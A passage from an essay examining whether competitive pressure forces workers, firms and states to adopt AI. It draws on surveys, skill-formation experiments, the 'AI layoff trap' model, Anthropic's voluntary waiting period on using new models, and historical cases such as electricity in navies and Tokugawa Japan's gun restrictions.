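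Another difficulty is that the laid-off workers had to recall their habits from a job they no longer had. About 80% had lost that job within the past year and 91% within two years. AI use was also rising quickly. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 50% of employees use it at least a few times a year, up from 46% a quarter earlier. Workers laid off earlier had less time to become users, though the adjustment for time since the layoff should remove much of this effect.

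A single survey also cannot show whether low AI use came before the prospect of a layoff or after it. A company that plans to close a department has little reason to buy it new software, and employees who expect to leave have little reason to learn it. People who take up new tools early may also be the ones their managers would have kept anyway. Gallup had no measure of job performance, and James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in skill or role could explain the gap. Gallup also does not list remote work among its adjustments, although fully remote workers were 25% of the laid-off group and 13% of the employed. If remote workers use AI more than average, as seems likely, adjusting for remote work would widen the gap.

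Even at face value, these figures show only weak selection against workers who don't use AI. Half of employed Americans used it once a year or less. Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs, although James and Pendell point out that employers who cited restructuring or cost-cutting may have had AI in mind. The survey's non-users include some who prefer to work unaided, such as a programmer who refuses an assistant, but also many who have no access to AI or no task that suits it, such as a roofer. Only 41% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had adopted AI.

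### Targets, token counts and spending caps

At some companies, management directly pressed employees to use AI. Employers measured use in tokens, the pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by token use, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore (2026) in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. Meta also ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

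A token target rewards employees for using more tokens, whether or not their work improves. It can therefore make the selection premise true even where the advantage premise is false. An engineer who writes better code without AI still loses a promotion that depends on token count. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who feel they must use AI even when it slows them down, and who lie about how much it has helped. Managers who believe them will overestimate the advantage of using AI and may raise the target.

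By the summer of 2026 some of these companies were pulling back, mainly because of the cost. Landymore cites a business where one employee used more than $150,000 worth of tokens in a month. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards. A senior Uber executive said that AI had not clearly raised productivity enough to match its cost, and the company soon limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta and AT&T also capped use.

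The retreat helps holdouts less than it might seem to. A cap of $1,500 a month limits the heaviest users but doesn't affect an engineer who uses no AI. The companies were protecting their budgets rather than their employees' skills, so they could bring the targets back if tokens become cheaper. Some employers never dropped them. In November, the Washington Post reported that workplaces were still requiring staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the report, in which Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, says that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking about it.

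These episodes resemble the temporary advantage that locked Lambiotte's simulated populations into AI use. Landymore notes that AI developers are in effect selling tokens below cost to attract customers, and a leaderboard adds to the reward for using them. Whether a few months of this can lock a workforce into AI use depends on how fast programmers lose and relearn skills, which the companies did not measure.

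### Supervisors who trust AI users less

Using AI can also damage a worker's standing. Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues published six studies of this in *The Leadership Quarterly*. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The researchers first hired people to write a social media post promoting a research platform and to report how many minutes they spent on it. Detection software then classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised.

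Other participants acted as supervisors. They saw the classification but not the post, and chose whether to rely on the worker's time report or pay to check it. Relying on an honest report earned the supervisor $1.50 and the worker $0.75. Relying on an exaggerated report earned the supervisor nothing and the worker up to $1.50. Checking left the supervisor with $1.00. To maximize average earnings, a supervisor should therefore rely on a report only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest.

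The first study involved 392 full-time managers who had supervised people for an average of 10.5 years. Their predicted probability of relying on the report was 68% if the worker had written the post, 24% if an AI had written it, and 11% if the worker had plagiarized it. The gap between the first two groups remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was. It also appeared among managers who used AI themselves, and for both important and unimportant tasks.

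Some of this distrust may be sensible, because a worker who generates a post with AI in one minute can claim to have spent twenty, while someone who writes it without AI has less room to exaggerate. The game measures distrust about this kind of dishonesty, so it may overstate how much a manager would distrust the same employee on other matters. But managers also reported less trust on standard questionnaires, which suggests that suspicion about hours does not fully explain the distrust.

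The experiments show that some of the esteem Russell wants to preserve still exists, and that it can cost AI users money. In the two-firm game, disapproval worked as a penalty if the loss it caused exceeded the gain from delegating. But the researchers told the supervisors in these experiments who had used AI, and in an office supervisors often would not know. In 13 earlier experiments with more than 5,000 people, described in a University of Arizona article (2025), disclosing AI use lowered trust, so this kind of esteem gives workers a stronger reason to hide their AI use than to stop it.

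Managers' respect for unaided work also weakens when company policy favours AI. An explicit policy encouraging AI use was the only condition that made the trust penalty statistically insignificant. Employees who decline AI can therefore rely on that respect least in the companies that push AI hardest. Where management sets targets for token use but a supervisor remains sceptical, employees receive conflicting messages like those Hardin described, and risk a penalty whether or not they use AI.

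Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that the head of a technology recruiting company banned AI-written messages between colleagues after receiving a flood of them. Such a rule can survive competition because it also benefits the company, whose managers no longer have to read the messages.

### What accepting AI costs in skill

A worker who accepts AI may keep the job but lose some ability to do it unaided. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar Python programming library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the task about two minutes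 sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who repeatedly had the assistant debug their code scored lowest on the quiz, and those who handed over the whole task also did poorly. Those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did much better. The trial is only indirect evidence that relying on AI erodes skills, because the developers were new to the library and so failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. But programming tools change every few years, so failing to learn new ones has much the same practical effect as losing existing skills.

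*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. The control group, which never had the assistant, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

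Part of that gap was an artefact of how participants were screened. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. The second experiment instead screened participants with a separate test beforehand, which everyone took unaided. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

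In the second experiment, participants also said how they had used the assistant.

| Use of AI during practice | Share of the AI group | Solved unaided afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | n/a | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so this table does not prove that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. Both groups in the last two rows practised without AI, but those who had declined it solved 89% of the problems, while those who never had the option solved 77%. The people who declined were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the short test beforehand found no significant difference. Lower ability or motivation probably also explains some of the poor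 results among those who asked for answers.

The experiments also paid a flat fee, so skipping a problem did not reduce a participant's pay, whereas an employee who gives up on a task may have to explain why. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards, so Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use. The results show that people who let AI do their practice have practised less, and provide some evidence that they also become quicker to give up.

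*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports contrary results from a trial in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test of knowledge, and the gain lasted at least a week. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but when they wrote unaided a week later, they did better on style and relevance. These later gains were larger among students who used the AI to explain concepts. Having AI explain a new subject can apparently make people more capable when they later work without it.

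Workers could use AI and stay competent if they used it mainly to understand their work, but this takes longer than asking for the answer. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of people mainly asked for answers, although they had no deadline, no quota and nothing to gain from answering correctly. An employee who has a target for AI token use and a colleague who finishes twice as fast has more reason to ask for answers.

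### Using a product and wishing it away

Widespread use is poor evidence that people are glad a technology exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* by asking more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students they might later make a randomly chosen offer, which students would receive only if their answers implied they would accept it. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

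The researchers then asked about a month in which every participating student on the campus would leave at once. TikTok users would *pay* an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users would pay $6. People who used neither platform would pay more than users, since they were already missing what everyone else was talking about. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a product market trap. It has the same structure as the two-firm game, because using the product is better than being the only one without it but worse than nobody having it.

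The trap does not hold everyone. 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 46% of Instagram users did, so a ban would deprive many people of a platform they like. The answers were also not entirely consistent. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, which suggests that some would pay for a month's break but not for permanent abolition.

In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom how much they would pay for a teenager's three-month subscription to a leading AI platform. Parents offered over 60% more when they believed that 80% of other teenagers were using AI than when they believed that 20% were. Hearing about other teenagers' use did not significantly improve their opinion of the AI, so the researchers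 attribute the increase to social pressure.

Some of the parents also received information about the possible harm of AI to teenagers' skills. It changed their beliefs substantially and made them much more likely to support restrictions in schools, but had little effect on how much they would pay. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether persuasion works against competitive pressure, and the result supports the objection to the cultural remedy. But a short message is a much weaker treatment than years of education in a culture that prizes self-reliance, and parents choosing for a child may fear falling behind more than workers choosing for themselves.

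The same result suggests that a cultural movement that cannot persuade people to give up AI one at a time may still persuade them to vote for a limit on everyone, as with Schelling's hockey helmets. But parents have motives besides social pressure. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that 20% of those who supported a ban yet allowed their children to use AI said they feared the children would fall behind. More than 70% of parents thought AI would help their children in the short run. A rule would remove that benefit along with the pressure, and some parents might stop supporting it once they noticed.

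People can also ignore a formal rule. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts, but it penalizes only the platforms, not the children. A Becker Friedman Institute brief in May 2026 estimated that roughly one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that compliance had fallen to about 5% two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only if two-thirds of their peers did, and they regarded those who complied as less popular. For them, the law was closer to official advice than to a binding norm, and compliance started too far below the level that might have sustained it.

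Employers are better able to enforce a limit on AI at work. A company that can rank its staff by the tokens they use, or cap their AI spending at $1,500 a month, can also require them to do some tasks without AI and check that they have not used the company's account. It cannot easily check what they do on their own phones, and Meyers and his colleagues worry that distrust of AI users will lead more of them to hide their use. But the main obstacle is that an employer would have to pay for the slower work, while its competitors could hire the people it had trained.

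## Firms that hold back from AI

A firm that holds back from AI loses to its competitors only if they gain from using it. So far, most executives report no gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even if that 80% includes every non-user, about half of all the firms used AI and reported no effect.

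### How many firms are holdouts

Other studies from around the same time found far fewer users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reported that 18% of firms in a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance executives and found that more than half of their companies had invested in AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the annual reports of the large companies in the S&P 500 share index, and classed 21% of them as serious users of AI in 2025.

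| Study | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries | The firm actively uses AI | About 70% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US, median of 118 employees | The firm has invested in AI | More than half |
| Bonney and colleagues | US, all sizes | AI in at least one business function | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment |
| Bonney and colleagues | US, all sizes | Workers use AI for their tasks | 23%, or 41% weighted by employment |
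| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 | AI in production or deep in the business | 21% |

Firm size explains part of the difference. Small firms use AI less, and in an unweighted count a plumber with one employee has the same weight as a bank. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on what counts as using AI. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and Yu and colleagues report that 10% said yes. In November the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the figure jumped. It had risen by only 4 percentage points over the preceding year, so the new wording probably explains most of the jump. The S&P 500 figure would be 82% instead of 21% if it included early exploration, because only 18% of those companies showed no sign of adopting AI in 2025.

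According to Census figures, the typical American firm without AI competes mostly with other firms that don't use it, so it is not a holdout. Holdouts are mainly very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where adoption reaches 50% to 60%. Some of these may not be true holdouts, since Bonney and colleagues found that employees sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it.

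Most firms without AI also seem to be waiting rather than refusing. In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, more than 40% of companies did not invest in AI in 2025. Asked for the main reasons, 42% said that the technology was too immature and 36% that their workforce was not yet trained to use it. Better software and a training course would remove both objections. A company that values unaided skill for its own sake would need a reason that still applied once the technology worked well.

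### Whether AI users are pulling ahead

The finance executives thought AI had raised their companies' labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025, and expected 3.0% in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a smaller gain from the changes in revenue and staffing that the same executives attributed to AI, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The researchers think revenue is lagging behind real improvements. Executives may also be too optimistic, especially where employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them.

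A small productivity gain can determine which firms survive when profit margins are thin. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Suppose a competitor cuts its costs by that much and passes all of the saving on to customers. A firm that holds back from AI, makes $12 on every $100 of sales and matches the new price would make about $10.77 on the same goods. A firm that makes $2, as a supermarket might, would be left with about 63 cents. The forecast is an average over many firms, so a heavy user of AI could gain a larger lead.

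The S&P 500 study found a bigger difference in profits. Yu and colleagues scored each company's AI adoption from 1 (no evidence of adoption) to 5 (AI was a core part of the business). They compared companies with themselves over time, between 2016 and 2025, and with other companies in the same year. Deep adopters had a net profit margin 5.7 percentage points higher than non-adopters, a large gap given that the average margin was about 12%. The gap was about 5 points among technology companies and 12.6 points among the rest, although only 19 non-technology companies had reached the top score.

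Outside the technology sector, companies at the pilot stage had margins 2.7 points lower than non-adopters. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve. A company has to pay for data systems and reorganise its work before it sees any benefit, so a holdout may do better than its competitors for a while and fall behind once they finish these changes. But the gap shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared companies with others in the same sector and year.

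None of this proves that AI caused the higher profits. Successful companies can afford more AI, and good management may explain both the profits and the adoption. Yu and colleagues also found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, which is odd if AI was making staff more productive. Bonney and colleagues report that firms using AI more broadly perform better, but prior success or good management could explain that too.

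These studies bear on the advantage premise much more than on the selection premise. To test the selection premise, researchers would have to follow firms that declined AI and see whether they closed or lost customers more often than similar firms that adopted it. A survey of executives cannot do this alone, because it reaches only firms that still exist. The S&P 500 sample has a similar gap. The index replaces roughly 20 members in a typical year, but the sample contains only 510 companies over ten years, so it must leave out most of the companies that dropped out of the index.

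Apple has lagged in adopting AI without obvious damage. Since 2023 it has been the only one of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of leading US technology companies, without the top adoption score. Its share price fell in June 2025 after it announced AI features that disappointed investors. But when investors worried about an AI bubble at the turn of 2026, its shares held up better than those of several companies that had spent far more on AI. Apple can wait because it has an enormous base of loyal customers, which most holdouts lack.

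### How much time a holdout has

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, a firm that holds back has more time before its competitors use better AI to cut prices or improve products.

The surveys fit this view. Executives in the four-country study used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. Among the US firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call adoption "already widespread but shallow" in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a later summary of their survey. Employers who set token targets for their staff were trying to speed up adoption, with mixed results.

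As in Lambiotte's model, extra time helps most if the advantage of AI is temporary. If the advantage lasts, slow adoption only postpones the loss, unless the firm or its industry uses the delay to obtain a rule. But legislatures and professional bodies, which would make the rule, may change as slowly as the firms they would regulate. Kapoor and colleagues would object to using the delay merely to protect existing ways of working, because they argue that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks real improvements. They give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

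### The AI Layoff Trap

In the two-firm game, both firms ended up poorer because each lost staff who could catch the AI's mistakes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another way automation could leave every firm poorer, even if the AI makes no mistakes. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces its staff and they spend less, all the firms in the market share the lost sales, while the firm that replaced them keeps everything it saves on wages.

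Suppose there are five firms. A firm that automates saves 10, but its former workers then spend 30 less. This loss is spread equally across the five firms, so each loses 6.

| Firms that automate | Change in profit for each firm that automates | Change in profit for each firm that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | +4 | −6 |
| 2 | −2 | −12 |
| 3 | −8 | −18 |
| 4 | −14 | −24 |
| 5 | −20 | n/a |

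A firm that automates saves 10 and bears 6 of the resulting loss, so it gains 4 whatever the others do. All five firms therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. The last firm to hold back loses 24, and would lose 20 if it automated too.

The trap depends on the number of firms, and more competition makes it worse. Automating saves a firm 10 but causes a demand loss of 30, which is shared equally among all the firms. A monopolist would bear the full loss, so it would keep its workers. With three firms, each would bear 10 of the loss, which cancels out the saving, so none has a reason to automate. With four or more, each firm's share of the loss is smaller than the saving, so automation pays.

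Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a more general version in which each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate, and each further task is harder to hand over. Firms still automate more than they would if they decided together, even though they all foresee the fall in demand. They conclude that "no voluntary agreement among firms is self-enforcing". If the five firms promised to keep their workers, each could gain 4 by breaking the promise.

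This conclusion applies only to a promise without penalties in a game that firms play once. Suppose instead that firms compete every year and all automate as soon as one does. A firm that breaks the agreement then gains 4 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year. Breaking it is worthwhile only if the firm values next year's profit at less than a sixth of this year's. The agreement could still fail if firms can hide what they automate, or if a newcomer enters the market without having promised anything. Competition law may also forbid such an agreement.

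An agreement doesn't have to include all five firms. Two of them would gain from a court-enforceable contract not to automate, because when either one automates, it saves 10 but the two together lose 12. If the other three automate, the two holdouts are each at −18 instead of −20. The outsiders do better still, at −8, as in Schelling's coalitions.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges firms for the harm they do to others. In the example, the tax would be 24, the part of the loss of 30 that falls on the other four firms. Any tax above 4 would stop automation here, but a tax of 24 would still allow it where the saving exceeded the whole loss. They also find that retraining workers or giving them shares in the firm makes the problem smaller without eliminating it, while a universal basic income or a tax on capital income doesn't change how much firms automate. By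 the same reasoning as for the tax, public praise for firms that keep their workers would help only if the firms valued it at more than 4.

The figures of 10 and 30 may overstate how severe the trap is. Workers cannot cut their spending by more than they earned, so a loss of 30 means they earned at least 30. If replacing them saves only 10, the AI must cost at least two-thirds as much as they did. In one of the paper's own illustrations, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage and the demand loss is only half the saving. Firms acting together would then still automate, though only half as much as they do under intense competition. The illustration also assumes workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. This could be roughly true for a whole economy, but not for an industry such as engineering, whose workers buy little of what it produces.

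### Whether skilled workers are a shared resource

The trap concerns demand, so it would catch firms even if their former workers forgot nothing. A similar trap might arise with skills, since firms in the same trade recruit from a shared pool of workers. A firm that stops training beginners keeps the whole saving, while the later shortage of experienced people affects every firm that wants to hire them. If the saving is 10 and the shortage costs five firms 30 in total, shared equally, the table above applies unchanged.

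However, firms are unlikely to share the loss equally. Laid-off workers can cut their spending at many firms at once, but a trained employee often stays with the same firm for years. In the example, a firm will continue training if it would bear more than a third of the loss. Firms whose staff rarely leave, or whose methods are of little use elsewhere, may therefore preserve skills out of self-interest. Firms in a trade where people change jobs every two years have much less reason to do so.

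In the layoff trap, a holdout loses sales when competitors automate and gets nothing in return. But if a firm keeps training staff after its competitors stop, its experienced staff become scarcer and more valuable. It could profit by selling work that its competitors can no longer do, if clients still want that work. However, its staff could also demand higher wages or leave, and then much of the benefit would go to them.

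Timing makes the skills problem harder to solve. Laid-off workers cut their spending within months, but a firm that stops hiring beginners may not run short of experts for a decade. By then, the managers who made the decision may have left. They may also have been right, if AI has learned to do the experts' work. A tax like Pigou's would have to charge firms for failing to train people rather than for using AI, because a firm can use AI heavily and still train many people. Britain's apprenticeship levy is a rough precedent. It charges large employers and lets them spend the money on training.

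### Anthropic's waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, limited its own use of its new models and asked for a law that would make its competitors do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the policy in an essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The policy aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The company also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's alignment.

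Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14 days, so nobody has to work without AI. The policy is meant to keep AI under control rather than to preserve skill. But it gives up some of the benefit of delegation, and that benefit seems to be large in AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

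*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes how esteem can change what companies do. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Esteem works as a penalty here because companies without the practice lose people they wanted to hire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in. Amodei considers the effect powerful but still wants legislation.

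Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and says it may get longer. Even so, the difference gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do alone than it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

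The voluntary steps may not slow AI development much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model's median estimate is that the postponed training run will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the company kept to the 14-day wait as AI research sped up, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

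Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate when AI would far surpass people. In their estimates, a 14-day waiting period delayed that point by 37 days, and a 60-day period delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

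Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, since a company could lose its lead in six weeks even if the delay barely changed when the industry as a whole reached a given capability. The company would then lose much by holding back, with little benefit to the public.

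Outsiders also have difficulty checking how much a company has given up. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Some sacrifices are more visible. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. Amodei also wants the law to place independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, which would make a false claim of restraint harder to sustain.

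### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had told the AI companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred to rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do.

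Asking companies to slow down voluntarily runs into the problem in the two-firm game. Liability, by contrast, changes what companies stand to lose. But a court can award damages only for an injury that somebody can prove, and no one can sue a company merely for starting its research two weeks too early. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability.

The plan's likely effects on competition are mixed. Compulsory audits and risk assessments would burden a small developer more than Anthropic, but a waiting period would hold back whichever company has the newest model and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also says that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, a position Mowshowitz approves of. A company seeking shelter from regulation would probably ask for immunity. Asking for a rule is poor evidence of motive, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma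 would do it, and so would a market leader hoping to burden its competitors.

Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have called for limits too, which means much of the American industry now says it would accept some rules. Companies would still need the government to enforce them, and a US law would not necessarily bind developers in China. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also rejects an outright pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

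## States and military restraint

The argument against self-reliance usually looks strongest when it concerns armies, because states, unlike companies, cannot ask a higher authority to enforce a limit on AI. A country that insists on slower, human decisions could lose a war to one that delegates them to AI. There is good evidence that rivalry makes governments adopt technology faster, but much less evidence that governments that adopt late lose.

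### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They calculated the annual growth in units per person in each country, and dropped a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country. They compared this growth with an index of how unevenly power was spread among states, which is high when a few states have most of the world's soldiers, military spending, population, city-dwellers, steel production and energy use. They expect more rivalry when the index is low, because a state much weaker than its opponent usually backs down, while closely matched states may both escalate.

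The model predicts that adoption grew by 5.6% a year, instead of 4.26%, when the index was one standard deviation below its average. Over ten years, a country's stock of a technology would grow by about three-quarters rather than about half. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a war, made the effect about a fifth larger.

In their explanation, established firms lobby against a new technology and consumers lobby for it, but everyone loses if another state defeats or coerces the country. As a dispute becomes more likely, firms have less reason to resist and the government has more reason to overrule them. Their example is Sweden, whose parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853, over a thousand miles away. Supporters then compared railways to fortifications and won the vote, and by the early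 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue. Much like the opponents of Swedish railways, a movement for self-reliance could hold out only while the country felt safe.

The statistical evidence is weaker than 82,567 observations would normally provide, because the index has only one value per year for the whole world, and fewer than 200 different values in total. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the analysis with one observation per year. The link remained, though it shrank by about a third once they accounted for the spread of democracy. Changes in the index also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this does not prove causation.

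Their study supports half of the selection premise, that states copy each other under pressure. It does not test the other half, because they did not examine what happened to countries that adopted late. They also suggest that when power is concentrated in a few states, those states find it easier to cooperate in holding a technology back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If two countries dominate military AI, an agreement between them may be easier to reach than one among ten equals.

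### How long a late adopter has

Allan Dafoe, who developed military–economic adaptationism, has also studied how slowly military competition can work. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only after people change the equipment and organisations around them. Electricity is the standard example, and Ding and Dafoe think AI is plausibly another.

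Electricity took decades to change warfare. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet had director firing, in which a central controller fires all the guns together. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, which relied on a discovery of 1888, became important only in the Second World War. Many experts expected electric death rays, but most of the gains came in communications.

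Submarines, which had few uses outside war, spread much faster. The US Navy acquired its first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. A country that adopts AI late may therefore have decades to catch up overall but only a few years to respond to a particular weapon, such as a drone that finds its own targets.

Ding and Dafoe think that late adopters don't always catch up. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. They conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Some forms of restraint therefore put a country at much less of a disadvantage than others. A country with many AI engineers could keep people in charge of certain military decisions and reverse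 the policy quickly if it proved dangerous. A country that kept AI out of its whole economy would find it much harder to change course. This difficulty matters for Russell's hope for a competent human race, which concerns the whole economy.

Ding and Dafoe rely mainly on one historical case, electricity, and AI may spread faster. Installing software takes less time than rewiring a fleet, but an army would still need trained people, and some officers would still resist losing authority.

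### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan the best-known example of a country that renounced a superior weapon. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary, the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years, until Commodore Perry arrived with American warships. If Perrin is right, a culture that admired the sword achieved something close to what Russell wants.

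Japan had adopted firearms eagerly. Matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, arrived from abroad in 1543 according to the traditional account. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30% of the Japanese army in Korea. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 after more than a century of civil war, then restricted who could make and own guns. From 1607, gunsmiths in Nagahama, a leading gun-making centre, needed official approval for their work. The government eventually paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not sell weapons secretly to earn a living. Later edicts required villagers to have gun licences.

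The shoguns could enforce these limits because they had power over every likely rival. Regional lords had to spend much of their time in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. In the 1630s the shoguns also confined foreign trade to a few supervised channels, which made it hard for a lord to buy weapons abroad. No foreign army threatened the country for two centuries.

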